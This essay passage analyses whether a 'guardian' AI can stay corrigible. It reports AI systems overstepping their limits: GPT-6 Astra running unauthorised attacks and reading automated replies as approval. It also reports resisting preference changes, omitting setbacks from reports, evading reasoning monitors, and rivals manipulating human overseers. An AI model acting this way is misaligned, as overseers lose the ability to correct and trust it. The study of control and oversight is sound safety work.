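Most of these disadvantages come from having good values, so a guardian that answered to nobody would still have them. Premise 5 therefore gives less support to trusting the guardian's values than it seems to. An autonomous guardian would gain some speed and keep its strange moves, but if it refused to cut off hospitals, the rival would still have options it lacked. To match the rival in every respect, the guardian would have to stop caring about the people it was protecting.

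Carlsmith admits that choosing the opponent from all possible value systems makes his argument easier, since a real rival may have limits of its own. He also doubts that competitiveness can be measured on a single scale, since a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land. Similarly, a guardian can openly rent a data centre, but a rival that has to hide can't. The success of liberal societies against dictatorships leads some people to hope that decent values win in the long run, but Carlsmith points out that this is only about a hundred years of evidence about a very large range of possible political strategies. His own answer is to prevent or limit some kinds of competition, though he finds the possible results, including tyranny and stagnation, frightening.

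### Whether planning itself leads to resistance

The comparison with a security guard assumes that the guardian will keep taking direction. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who led the 2015 paper on corrigibility, doubt that a sufficiently capable planner would do so. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* reproduces their reasoning from the online material for their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

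Yudkowsky and Soares start from the fact that most goals are easier to achieve if nobody changes them. An AI that wants to fill the world with titanium cubes has a reason to keep wanting them, because there will be fewer cubes if it stops. People also protect their values. Most would refuse a pill that made them want to commit murder, even if they would enjoy it afterwards. A guardian AI that cared about beating rivals would have a reason to resist retraining, because it would expect to beat fewer of them afterwards. Yudkowsky and Soares mention a 2024 experiment in which Claude 3 Opus, an AI model made by Anthropic, resisted changes to its preferences. They say well-informed people already expected this in the 2000s.

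Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that intelligence works against corrigibility. An AI solves hard problems by finding strategies that its programmers didn't expect and by getting around obstacles. A rule that it must stop when the officials say so is an obstacle to many goals, so the AI will use the same thinking that makes it good at its job to find ways around the rule. They therefore call corrigibility "anti-natural". Programmers could tell the AI to suspend its problem-solving whenever they want to correct it, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect such exceptions to be fragile. They think that trying to make an AI both very capable and very corrigible will probably ruin one quality or both.

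Yudkowsky and Soares base their confidence partly on failed attempts to design a correctable AI. MIRI ran workshops where mathematicians, including an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist, tried to describe a simplified AI that would let people switch it from one goal to another. Nobody had a really good idea. Yudkowsky and Soares think that if a correctable AI had a natural design, a simple version of it should have turned up in these models. They concede that the world has put far more effort into string theory than into this problem.

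Yudkowsky and Soares's argument about goals holds for most goals, but not for the single goal that Harms proposes, because an AI that protected that goal would stay correctable. They reply that training may not produce exactly that goal. An AI might behave correctably in tests for some other reason, such as playing a part it learned from human writing. As it became more capable, the difference between its actual goal and the intended one could become dangerous, and it would then protect the wrong goal.

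In a debate recorded by Doom Debates, Harms predicts that people who try to build a corrigible superintelligence will fail, and says that aiming for corrigibility might leave them with five problems to solve instead of six. Gillen says that if people understood AI much better, he would aim for corrigibility rather than try to load human values into an AI.

Better planning doesn't always make rules less effective. A chess program can search millions of lines of play without ever moving a rook diagonally, because it searches only legal moves. But a rule against manipulating the officials is not as exact as the rules of chess, and the guardian would have to apply it in situations that nobody imagined when writing it. The better the guardian is at finding unusual plans, the more likely it is to find one that satisfies the rule's wording but defeats its purpose.

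The argument is also more worrying when the stabilising task is open-ended than when it is the single emergency that makes premise 4 look obvious. A guardian whose task ends tomorrow morning has a reason to stay switched on tonight, but little reason to prevent officials from retraining it next month. If it had to keep dangerous AI out of the world for fifty years, it could lose much more from one mistaken correction.

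The failed workshops are weaker evidence because their search was short. In 2026, researchers proposed a method for making goals correctable, which also suggests that the search isn't over.

### Evidence from GPT-6 Astra

Recent tests address one part of this argument: whether more capable AI models stay within the limits that people set. On 28 September 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had begun releasing that month, attacked software outside the scope of its task more often than earlier OpenAI models did. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of its runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 never did. After AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only certain listed parts of the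 simulation were in scope, GPT-6 Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did, although Yudkowsky and Soares would expect more capable models to cross more limits. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement, and sometimes took this as approval even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. In the 3 a.m. scene, a badly worded out-of-office message from the officials could cause the same problem.

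Treating a vague answer as approval is a serious fault in a guardian, but it isn't the same as resisting correction. AISI tested whether the model kept to its task, not whether it would let people retrain it or switch it off. AISI had also turned off the filters that normally block such attacks, and the model may have behaved differently because it noticed signs that it was in a simulation. Still, AISI thinks the model might attempt the same thing outside one.

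OpenAI's own results suggest the opposite. The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила GPT‑6 Astra*, a Russian news report on the launch, describes an internal test based on the Hugging Face break-in. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-6 Astra never exceeded its authority, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases. OpenAI also found GPT-6 Astra significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take harmful unauthorised actions in realistic office and browsing tasks.

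The two models rank differently depending on the test, so these results don't establish that greater ability makes a model less obedient. One possible explanation is that developers trained away a known failure but left its cause in place, which is Gillen's worry about patching. The tests may also just measure different things. On 9 September, OpenAI added a caution to its safety report, *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

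In late September, OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company said the model wasn't as good as it wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what kind of work it had done. This is evidence that the problem was serious enough to give up a release, but only weak evidence that planning ability caused it, because a model could also overstep its instructions through carelessness. OpenAI could withhold the model because it still had power over it. Harms compares this to a boss who controls an employee through pay and dismissal, but has less control as the employee becomes more powerful.

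OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. By then it had resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. The new model was also more likely to omit known obstacles from its reports, showed more signs of recognising tests, and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading over time, so he takes similar scores as a sign that developers are losing ground.

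The missing obstacles are directly relevant to premise 2. Officials who can't follow a 3,000-step campaign depend on the guardian's account of its progress. If the guardian leaves out the setbacks, they won't know when to use the off switch.

A later AISI test measured the models' ability rather than their obedience. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a well-protected simulated company network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. AISI gave the models an objective but no method. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. A fault in the simulated network gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Yudkowsky and Soares describe AIs finding routes that nobody planned for, as these models did, but here the attack itself was the assigned task. A person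 approving each experiment would have needed to understand network protocols, cryptography and the inner workings of operating systems.

The network had no security team responding to the attack, so the test doesn't show how the models would do against an active defender. AISI also said that having a human steer the agent could improve the results. If that is true of defence as well, a guardian working with a skilled person might have an advantage over a rival working alone. AISI didn't measure how much the models could help a human attacker, so the size of that advantage is not yet known.

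## Standing orders and how much trust they require

The officials in the 3 a.m. scene could have settled most of the matter the afternoon before by telling the guardian what it was protecting, which buildings it could disconnect and which machines it must leave alone. With standing orders like these, the guardian can act within seconds while the officials sleep. In the morning they can read its log, undo what they dislike, and narrow its permissions or switch it off.

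This middle course of standing orders would avoid premise 2, because nobody has to approve anything at 3 a.m., and would weaken premise 5, because the guardian no longer waits for approval. Premise 3 is the obstacle, because orders written in advance can't cover everything that happens. The guardian must therefore use its judgement, and according to premise 3 an AI that does so is relying on its own values.

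### Approving rules instead of actions

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* describes a version of this arrangement for software security. An accountable person sets an "action envelope", a class of actions with limits on how far they may go. Inside the envelope the software acts at machine speed, while a supervisor can veto or halt it and staff check a sample of its actions afterwards. Outside the envelope it needs permission, and it may not take an action that can't wait for an answer. Only people may change the envelope.

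For a guardian, the rule about actions that can't wait matters most. By adopting it, the officials agree in advance to lose some fights.

People seem to pay more attention to a plan than to its individual steps. Anthropic's programming assistant, Claude Code, asked users by default for approval before running a command, until Anthropic changed the default on several subscription plans in August 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests but rejected 39% of the plans the assistant showed them. Users may reject a plan because they want something different, so the figures don't prove that they would notice a dangerous one, but they are probably reading the plans.

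The same data show how standing orders can go wrong. Users can write rules that let Claude Code run certain commands without asking, and by June 2026 about half of the active users of its command-line version had done so. Anthropic counts 5% who allowed every command and another 43% whose rules amounted to nearly the same thing, for example by allowing any Python program. Most were presumably tired of interruptions. If a guardian woke officials eleven nights in a row, they might well write equally broad orders.

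### When a guardian may act without asking

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* gives five conditions that justify more autonomy:

1. People can undo the action.
2. Something independent of the software can check it, and somebody has measured how independent the check is.
3. There is less time to decide than a competent reviewer needs.
4. There are so many decisions that reviewers would start approving them without looking.
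5. Delay itself helps the attacker.

People may want software to act alone when there is too little time, there are too many decisions, or an attacker gains from delay, but none of these makes it safe. A guardian in the middle of a fight could nearly always claim that its actions were urgent, so the paper allows an urgent action only if people can undo it or an independent check supports it.

The table applies the conditions to three things a guardian might do. The paper covers only software and warns that physical systems, where people often can't undo an action, need separate treatment. The entries on power cuts and strikes therefore go beyond what the paper covers.

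| Condition | Quarantining a server | Cutting power to a data centre | Striking a facility |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can undo it | Yes, if somebody has tested the restoration | Partly, because power returns quickly but lost work and services may not | No |
| An independent check exists | Often, such as a fixed rule that detects mass copying | For whether the power is off, but less often for whether a rival is inside | Rarely before the strike |
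| Too little time for review | Usually | Yes for a program copying itself out, no for a long training run | Rarely |
| Too many decisions to review | Yes, perhaps hundreds a day | No | No |
| Delay helps the attacker | Yes | Yes, if the program is about to leave | Sometimes |

Quarantining a server comes closest to meeting all five. The paper would let software isolate a working machine if staff have tested a way to restore it automatically. Otherwise, a person would approve each case. The server that holds a hospital's records fails this test until staff have rehearsed restoring it. That rehearsal takes an afternoon and would remove part of the 3 a.m. dilemma.

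Whether the guardian should cut the power depends on what is in the building. If it holds a suspicious training run with months to go, the guardian should ask the officials first. If a rival is about to copy itself out, the officials might allow the cut in advance, but only for buildings whose owners have agreed to it and moved essential services elsewhere. The guardian would then need a list of those buildings, which is much easier for officials to check than a theory of when power cuts are justified.

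A strike on a facility fails the conditions that would make it safe, and it is usually not urgent. A building takes months to construct and doesn't move, so officials have time to discuss it. The difficult case is a facility that is about to release something within minutes. The paper is not entirely consistent here. Its assignment rules would allow an urgent, irreversible action if a good independent check supported it, but its definition of an envelope admits only actions that people can reverse in tolerable time. Under the definition, the guardian would not strike and the officials would accept the consequences. Governments have occasionally made the opposite choice by giving advance authority to launch nuclear weapons, though to human commanders rather than an AI.

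### Mission command

Armies have long had to deal with absent superiors. After Napoleon defeated Prussia at Jena, Prussian reformers concluded that officers in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did. Their reforms led to the approach now called mission command. According to the U.S. Army's manual on the subject, *ADP 6-0* (2019), a commander gives a subordinate a clear goal, the resources to reach it and a time limit, and the subordinate decides how to reach it. The subordinate works within the commander's intent, a short statement of the operation's purpose and intended outcome. The Prussian system expected subordinates to act on what they saw, even if that meant breaking an earlier directive.

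The manual also quotes an American regulation of 1905 that would suit a guardian well. Under it, when the person giving an order can't foresee the circumstances, the order should stress the objective and "leave open the means to be employed".

Rules of engagement limit how soldiers may pursue that purpose by stating when they may use force and against whom. According to a summary by the bookseller Blackwell's, the 2012 edition of the doctrine makes commanders at all levels responsible for ensuring that soldiers follow these rules and the law of war. A platoon with orders to secure a bridge may choose its own route, but it may not fire on a crowd to get there sooner. A guardian's standing orders would need a purpose, to guide it in situations that nobody foresaw in detail, and limits that hold even when breaking them would serve the purpose.

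Mission command also needs competent subordinates, mutual trust and a shared understanding of the situation. The manual's example of success is the 2003 "thunder runs", American armoured raids into Baghdad. David Perkins, who commanded a brigade there, credits superiors who made their intent clear, trusted their subordinates' judgement and took responsibility for the risks. The second Patriot loss, in the same invasion, shows what can happen without shared understanding. An officer ordered crews to get their launchers ready, and a system in automatic mode fired.

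Armies find this hard even among people. In the U.S. Army's *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of mission command*, General Stephen Townsend, then head of the Army's training command, says that many soldiers find mission command "confusing or insincere" because practice differs from what the doctrine promises.

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose commanding AI-enabled military systems in a similar way. People would set the intent, the acceptable risk and the constraints, and machines would carry out the task. Hepworth and colleagues consider the usual demand for "meaningful human control" too limiting because it assumes that machines have little autonomy and that people manage every detail. But when they ask whether a machine can meet the principles of mission command, they answer "Yes and No" for several, depending on what the machine does and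 how people work with it.

The military comparison makes standing orders look safer than they would be for an AI, which might have an officer's freedom to act with few of the same safeguards. An officer shares years of training and a lifetime of ordinary human knowledge with her commander, and she fears court martial. She knows without being told that she shouldn't burn down a town to give her engineers light. She also can't copy herself or outthink the whole general staff.

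### Three kinds of trust

American doctrine defines mutual trust, in a passage quoted in From the Green Notebook's *The Science and Art of Command* (2022), as shared confidence that people "can be relied on and are competent". Reliability and competence are different things, and an agent acting alone may need a third quality as well:

- **Competence:** the guardian can find the rival and cut the right cable.
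- **Fidelity:** it uses that ability for what the officials meant, even where their wording is loose.
- **Final values:** it chooses well where neither the wording nor the purpose settles the matter.

The same distinction arises when a patient is unconscious. Doctors in the United States generally ask a relative what the patient would have wanted or, if nobody knows, what would be best for the patient. Answering the first question takes fidelity to the patient's wishes, while answering the second also draws on the relative's own view of what makes a life good.

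Anthropic's experience suggests that delegated judgement goes wrong today mostly through failures of competence and fidelity. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four reasons why a coding agent might do something dangerous. The agent can make an honest mistake about what a command will affect, which is a failure of competence. It can be overeager, understanding the goal and wanting to help but going further than the user would approve. When one user asked an agent to clean up old branches, which are parallel versions of a program, it set about deleting the copies on the shared server too. An attacker can hijack the agent by hiding instructions in something it reads, so that it serves the attacker's purpose. Finally, the agent can pursue a goal of its own, which Anthropic says it doesn't currently see in practice. The lack of such cases is weak evidence about final values,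 because an AI that hid its own goals well would leave much the same record.

Testers can measure competence in exercises, and fidelity by giving vague orders many times and comparing the results with what people wanted. Final values matter most in situations where nobody has said what they want, and testers are unlikely to have thought of those.

Premise 3 amounts to the claim that people who trust an AI to serve their purpose faithfully would sooner or later have to trust it to choose a purpose for them.

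### A rival in a hospital network

Suppose the standing orders tell the guardian to remove hostile programs and never to disconnect a hospital. The rival then enters a hospital's network, perhaps because it has noticed that the guardian leaves hospitals alone, and uses it to attack the pumping stations that supply a city's water. If the guardian isolates the hospital, a few patients whose machines need the network may die. If it doesn't, the city may lose its water. The guardian can't reach anyone, and the officials never discussed a case like this.

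A defender of premise 3 would say that the officials' purpose can't settle the case. They wanted to stop rivals and to spare hospitals, and never said which mattered more. One official might have isolated the hospital and another might have refused, so there may be no single answer to what they would have wanted, and the guardian has to supply one. It could describe this as interpreting its orders, but a guardian that cared slightly less about patients would have interpreted them differently. If the officials added a clause about hospitals and water, the rival could move somewhere it didn't cover, such as a prison or an air traffic control centre.

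Carlsmith, in a later essay on AI motivation, discusses two further difficulties that support this side. One is the "nearest unblocked neighbor" problem, in which an AI that wants an outcome but may not use the obvious method looks for the closest method that nobody has forbidden. The guardian might leave the hospital connected, as ordered, but slow its network to one message an hour. The other difficulty is how much weight a rule should have against the goal, since Carlsmith expects absolute bans to work badly. If the weight is too small, the goal overrides the rule, and if it is too large, the AI is too afraid of breaking the rule to be much use. In a stabilising task the goal may be preventing human extinction, and beside that any finite weight can look small, as the loss from an attack did in the waiting model. Any weights the guardian got from training are also its values.

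Carlsmith nevertheless rejects the conclusion that an AI must have the right final values to be safe. He contrasts a "sovereign" AI, whose values people trust so completely that it may shape the future without accepting correction, with an AI that safely follows instructions. The instruction-following AI checks whether its instructions allow each possible action, and drops the action if they don't. It won't disobey tonight in order to go on obeying for another ten years, because it isn't trying to maximise the amount of instruction-following in the world. In the hospital case, such a guardian would leave the hospital connected without having to weigh patients' lives against the water supply. It would try everything its orders allow, such as cutting the pumping stations off from the internet and ringing the engineers. If that failed, the city would lose its water.

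Carlsmith also thinks that this kind of motive tolerates errors better. An AI with a slightly wrong idea of a cat can still sort nearly all photographs of cats correctly, but if it tried to create the most cat-like thing possible, the same error could lead it to make something very strange. Similarly, a guardian with a slightly odd idea of what counts as disconnecting a hospital would still recognise most disconnections. Carlsmith offers this as an intuition and would like to see more rigorous arguments on both sides. The argument is also weaker against a rival that searches for cases the guardian would misjudge.

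The orders can also include a rule for situations they don't cover. For instance, they could tell the guardian to take only the mildest steps that people can undo, and to keep trying to reach someone. Harms's presumption against unapproved effects is a default of this kind. In an interview with the careers research organisation 80,000 Hours, he said he wants an agent that is "not trying to do the moral calculus". The guardian would still have to judge which steps are mild and can be undone, but these are mostly questions of fact.

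A default like this works only if the guardian keeps to it even when it believes the result will be terrible. Premise 3 is right to that extent, because the officials have to trust that the guardian cares more about staying within its orders than about saving the city. But the conclusion of the five premises also requires people to trust the guardian's idea of a good outcome, which is a different kind of trust. A bank's customers can trust a clerk not to steal without trusting her to decide who deserves the money.

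The officials can keep their absolute rules from contradicting each other by writing every one as a limit on the guardian's own actions and treating everything else as a goal to pursue within those limits. The guardian can always obey such limits, however many there are, by doing nothing. "Never disconnect a hospital" is a limit of this kind, but "never let a rival reach the water supply" demands an outcome that no guardian can be sure of achieving. If the officials made both orders absolute, the guardian might be unable to obey both in the hospital case and would have to decide for itself which to break. Under limits on action alone, the guardian must still choose among permitted actions, and its values may affect that choice, but the limits bound the damage.

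The drawback is that the guardian will sometimes lose when a sovereign AI with good values would have won. Carlsmith mentions an argument close to premise 5, that if attack is easier than defence, any world without a benevolent AI ruler or enforced limits on AI development will remain vulnerable to somebody who builds an AI ruler for themselves. He thinks nobody has defended the assumption about attack well enough. If it is true, he would ask obedient superintelligences to help deal with it, possibly by enforcing limits. That depends on well-meaning people having such systems before the attacker does. He also notes that a sovereign AI with perfect values would still take control away from people, and he doesn't think a perfectly benevolent dictator is clearly ideal.

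He is most optimistic about AIs of intermediate ability, whose options people can still restrict. He calls it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AIs to turn down power if their motives are strange. A guardian able to defeat a strong rival could easily be such an AI.

### AI systems as approvers

The officials could also keep an approval loop with a faster reviewer. Claude Code's auto mode, the default on several plans since August 2026, does this. When the assistant wants to run a command that could do real damage, a separate AI judges whether the user authorised it. This reviewer reads the user's messages and the assistant's commands, but not the assistant's explanations, so the assistant can't persuade it to make a bad decision. When the reviewer blocks a command, the assistant looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, a person has to take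 over.

Anthropic compared the AI approver with people by hiring 1,053 professional testers, who thought they were taking part in an ordinary coding study. At one point in each session, the request on the tester's screen changed to a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it, while the AI approver blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The waiting model assumed that reviewers catch nine in ten false alarms, which now looks generous for tired people working through a long queue.

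Anthropic sells the product and designed the comparison. The testers worked in a test environment where mistakes had no consequences for them, and officials deciding whether to cut off a hospital would presumably take more care. The planted commands were also obviously dangerous. In an earlier test, on 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped its instructions, the approver missed 17%, or about nine. Anthropic says the approver usually recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user's words authorised the action. For example, a user who asks for a proposed change to be tidied up hasn't agreed to let the assistant overwrite the shared record of earlier versions.

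These are failures of fidelity, so an AI approver is weakest at the task premise 3 is about. In the hospital case, the approver would have the same standing orders as the guardian, with the same gap. Anthropic tried to fix the problem by rewording the approver's instructions, but found no wording that did more good than harm. It still advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to working systems, and much of a guardian's work would consist of such changes.

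Keeping the assistant's explanations from the approver would also be harder in an emergency. An approver that sees only a command to isolate a hospital will refuse it, perhaps wrongly. It could decide better if it also saw the guardian's evidence about the rival, but the guardian could show only evidence that favours its command, and the rival could plant false evidence.

### Who approves the approver

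If the officials can't trust the guardian alone, it isn't obvious why they should trust a second AI to supervise it. Adding a third AI to supervise the second raises the same question. More approvers can still help if they make different mistakes. Suppose that 1% of the guardian's 10,000 proposed actions a day are harmful, and the approver generally misses one harmful action in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, ten harmful actions get through each day. If the approver was trained similarly and misses 60% of the guardian's own errors, 60 get through.

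*Builder, Defender, Breaker* calls the ratio between those miss rates the coincident-failure ratio, which is six in this example. It cites evidence that AI models increasingly make the same mistakes as they become more capable, and that a model acting as judge favours models like itself. Buying the approver from another company helps less than it seems to, because companies train on much of the same public data. In one experiment the paper describes, AI agents wrote 48 versions of the same program. A majority vote among three versions cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131, but the versions often failed together, especially where the specification was hard or ambiguous. Gaps in standing orders are ambiguous specifications, so a guardian and its approver would be most likely to make the same mistake there.

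Delegation makes the problem worse. When Claude Code hands part of a job to a helper program, the helper receives its instructions as if they came from the user, so everything it does looks authorised. Anthropic therefore checks the task before the handover as well as the work afterwards. A guardian might have thousands of helpers, and if one badly judged order got past the first check, each of them would appear to have the officials' permission to carry it out.

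The officials can end the chain with a check that needs no judgement about their purpose, such as a circuit breaker or a fixed rule that the guardian may disconnect at most three buildings an hour. Such checks can't tell a good action from a bad one, but they limit how much harm a mistaken guardian and a mistaken approver can do before morning. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, people still have to decide what the system is for, answer for what it does, and be able to stop it from outside. Somebody also has to choose the limit, and the right number on a quiet night could be disastrous during a large attack.

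People can also check a sample of the guardian's actions. If 60 of the day's roughly 10,000 actions were harmful and an official examined 100 at random, she would have about a 45% chance of drawing at least one that day and about a 98% chance within a week. If she recognised it as harmful, she could then narrow the standing orders. The paper predicts that, when there are very many actions, sampling catches more errors than approving each one, but it presents this as a hypothesis for others to test. Sampling suits server quarantines, which happen all the time, but it wouldn't help with the hospital decision, which the guardian might face only once.

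## The people who give approval as a point of attack

Standing orders, logs and spot checks all depend on the officials who write the orders, read the reports and hold the off switch. A rival that isn't fast or clever enough to beat the guardian can attack the officials instead, because it then only has to be cleverer or more ruthless than five people. It might lie to them about what the guardian is doing, threaten their families, bribe one of them, imitate a colleague's voice on the telephone, or kill them.

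This supports premise 5 for a reason unrelated to speed. Even a guardian that acts within seconds under excellent standing orders will lose if its principals tell it to stop at the wrong moment and it obeys.

### False orders

A corrigible guardian has to obey its principals, but not an impostor who has learned their password. If the rival forges a shutdown order, the guardian can ignore it and still be corrigible, provided it can recognise the forgery.

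*Mad Fiction* (Blair, 2014), a review of a book on American nuclear accidents, describes how the US Navy handled this problem. In the 1990s a secret Pentagon investigation found that hackers could take over the main radio site that sends launch orders to Trident missile submarines in the Atlantic. The Navy rewrote its procedures so that crews would not immediately carry out an unexpected launch order. The Air Force's Minuteman crews got no such rule, because their missiles might not survive the delay in a surprise attack.

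Checking an order to stop is less disruptive for a guardian than checking an approval to act, because it can keep fighting while it calls the official back on another line. The check delays a genuine order to stop by a couple of minutes.

A valid code doesn't show who made the decision, though. In an article published by Global Zero (2020), Blair, a former launch officer, recalls a night during Richard Nixon's presidency when his crew took out their launch keys, strapped themselves in and waited for the order to fire. Nobody in the bunker suspected that Nixon had gone to bed "under the influence" and knew nothing of the alert, which his aides had ordered.

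### A city held hostage

Verification doesn't help when the order is genuine. Suppose the rival has hidden a weapon in a city of a million people. It tells the officials that it will set the weapon off at 4 a.m. unless they switch off the guardian, which can't find the weapon in time. If the officials decide to give in, their shutdown order is genuine.

A corrigible guardian would tell the officials what it expects the rival to do next and then shut down, leaving the rival with its weapon and without its opponent. The 2015 conditions make no exception for orders given under threat. Harms wants an AI to protect a principal who has been captured, but these officials are free and well informed, and their fear for other people is a good reason to give an order.

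A value-aligned guardian would compare the likely losses. If it counted only lives, and thought that shutting down would raise the chance of the rival killing all eight billion people by one percentage point, it would expect compliance to cause 80 million deaths on average and would refuse. It would comply if the increase were below one in 8,000, so a rival that asked for something smaller, such as ten minutes without interference at one data centre, might well get it. The rival can therefore exploit the guardian's concern for the city without involving any officials.

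An attacker who knew all this beforehand would take it into account. If getting rid of the guardian is worth 100 to the rival, and taking the city hostage means a loss of 10 in effort and exposure, the threat is worth making when the officials are more than 10% likely to give in. Humane officials with a working off switch are probably more likely than that to give in. If the rival were sure nobody would give in, it would have no reason to take a hostage for this purpose, and the city would be safer.

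Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote about bargaining and nuclear strategy, made this kind of reasoning famous in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He argued that negotiators often gain strength from being visibly unable to make concessions. They can achieve this by bargaining through an agent whose instructions are hard to change, or through one with motives of its own. For example, an insurance company handling a driver's claim can threaten to go to court more credibly than the driver can, because it has a reputation to protect in later cases.

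A value-aligned guardian resembles the insurance company, since it would fight on for its own reasons. But the officials could use Schelling's other method and keep a corrigible guardian. They could announce in advance that no shutdown order will take effect while somebody is threatening a city, and build the guardian so that they can't change this rule during a crisis. The rival would then gain nothing by frightening them.

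The announcement works only if the rival hears it, believes it and has no other reason to attack the city. If any of these conditions fails, a million people may die because of a rule the officials can no longer change. The rule also needs somebody to decide when a threat exists. A guardian that wanted to stay switched on would have a reason to report threats constantly, so the officials would have to leave that decision to people or a separate device, and the rival might fool either.

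The officials also have a reason to refuse without having committed to it in advance. Institute for Security and Technology (2020), in a paper on nuclear command systems, points out that a target has little reason to comply with threats if the weapons might be used even when it crosses no red line. Officials who gave in would be trusting a hostile AI to spare the city after they had switched off the one system able to fight it. If they doubt that it would, giving in is a bad bargain, and a guardian may truthfully tell them so. The hostage case is therefore an argument against an off switch that frightened people can use instantly, but a much weaker one against corrigibility itself or for an AI that answers to nobody.

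### Talking the officials round

The rival may not need a hostage if it can persuade the officials that the guardian is dangerous. The best evidence on how persuasive AI systems are comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). It reports four experiments, with 18,978 text conversations, in which AI systems and skilled humans tried to persuade 6,923 people recruited online. The AI competed with the experts and did not try to persuade them.

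In the first experiment, people rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, talked to a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a human or an AI. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had helped choose the topics, had done about eight hours of paid research and could win prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved people 8.3 points further than a chat about a neutral subject did. The AI systems moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did, and 8.2 points further than ordinary members of the public did.

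Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of the debaters a tool for practising against the AI that had beaten them. The tool also showed what the AI would have said at any point in their old conversations. The AI still led them by 4.1 points. Its lead disappeared only when the researchers made it write as people do, in messages of about 50 words that took about 90 seconds to arrive. Normally it replied in under a second with nearly 300 words, and it made about 37 checkable factual claims in a conversation, compared with 12 under these limits. People mostly could not tell which claims were false, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

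The AI also changed what people did. In the last experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to an AI gave about 21 pence more than the comparison group, while those who had talked to professional fundraisers gave about 7 pence more.

Officials who guard an off switch should be better protected than these volunteers, because they would expect hostile messages, could refuse to have the conversation, and would have more at stake than an opinion on British policy or a pound. Shifting 13 points on a scale is also a much smaller step than breaking a security rule. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among people who already knew the subject well (5.4 points, against 7.0 among those who knew less), but they didn't test whether training helps people resist.

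Other differences favour the rival. It could choose its moment, study each official for months, pose as a friend and mix arguments with threats. It would also need an official to stay persuaded only long enough to give approval, so it matters little that most of the effect in the study wore off. Among people surveyed again, typically ten months later, the effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The study gives good reason to think that a rival would argue better than any human the officials have met, but no estimate of how often it would succeed.

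The result for the slowed AI suggests a defence. The officials could accept outside messages only in short pieces, with a pause between them, and have a colleague check each factual claim. They would need the same precautions with the guardian, which talks to them every day and would presumably be just as persuasive if it wanted to stop them from using the switch.

### Always and never

Governments have had to protect nuclear weapons against the same attacks. In *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, a chapter comparing nuclear and cyber operations, Feaver and Geers describe what specialists call the always-never dilemma. Political leaders wanted nuclear weapons to be always available, even after a surprise attack, and never used by accident or without permission. Measures that help with one demand often make the other harder to meet. Feaver and Geers add a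 third demand, strict civilian control, which can make both harder to meet.

An off switch poses a similar dilemma, because it should always stop the guardian when the officials really want that, but never when a rival has forged the order or forced them to give it.

The United States prepared for the possible loss of its president by delegating authority in advance. From 1957, President Eisenhower's instructions allowed commanders to use nuclear weapons when there was no time to get a decision from him. Until the mid-1970s, as many as seven senior commanders held some such authority. A plan called Furtherance provided for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China "in the event the President has been killed or cannot be found". In 1968 President Johnson's advisers proposed allowing a response against only one of them.

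Delegation removes the enemy's reason to kill the president, but it has a flaw that Feaver and Geers attribute to human nature. Delegation is meant for when nobody can reach the political leadership, so the commander must already have everything needed to issue a valid order without the president. The commander can therefore also make an unauthorised order look authorised to everyone further down the chain of command. Similarly, a guardian that can keep fighting after its officials are dead can also keep fighting when they are alive and object.

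Civilians also had to rely on the commanders' motives. General Curtis LeMay, who ran the American bomber force and believed he had this authority, told a presidential commission in 1957 that if he saw Soviet aircraft massing for an attack, he would destroy them before they took off. Blair writes that LeMay's successor, Thomas Power, believed during the Cuban missile crisis that he could order an attack himself if he lost contact with President Kennedy, who had neither renewed nor revoked Eisenhower's letters. Schelling's theory would suggest that an enemy might find such men's threats convincing, but a president who wanted to avoid war had reason to worry about them too.

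### Perimeter

The Soviet leadership rejected advance delegation, which was foreign to a system run from the top. According to Blair, it dug deep command bunkers and built an apparatus, known as the "dead hand", that automated retaliation. In an American public radio interview carried by KPBS (2009), the journalist Nicholas Thompson describes the system, called Perimeter, as less automatic. Someone in the defence ministry has to turn it on in a crisis. It then checks for evidence of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it finds some, it tries to contact the ministry, and shuts off if anyone answers. If nobody does, it passes the power to launch to a junior officer in a bunker.

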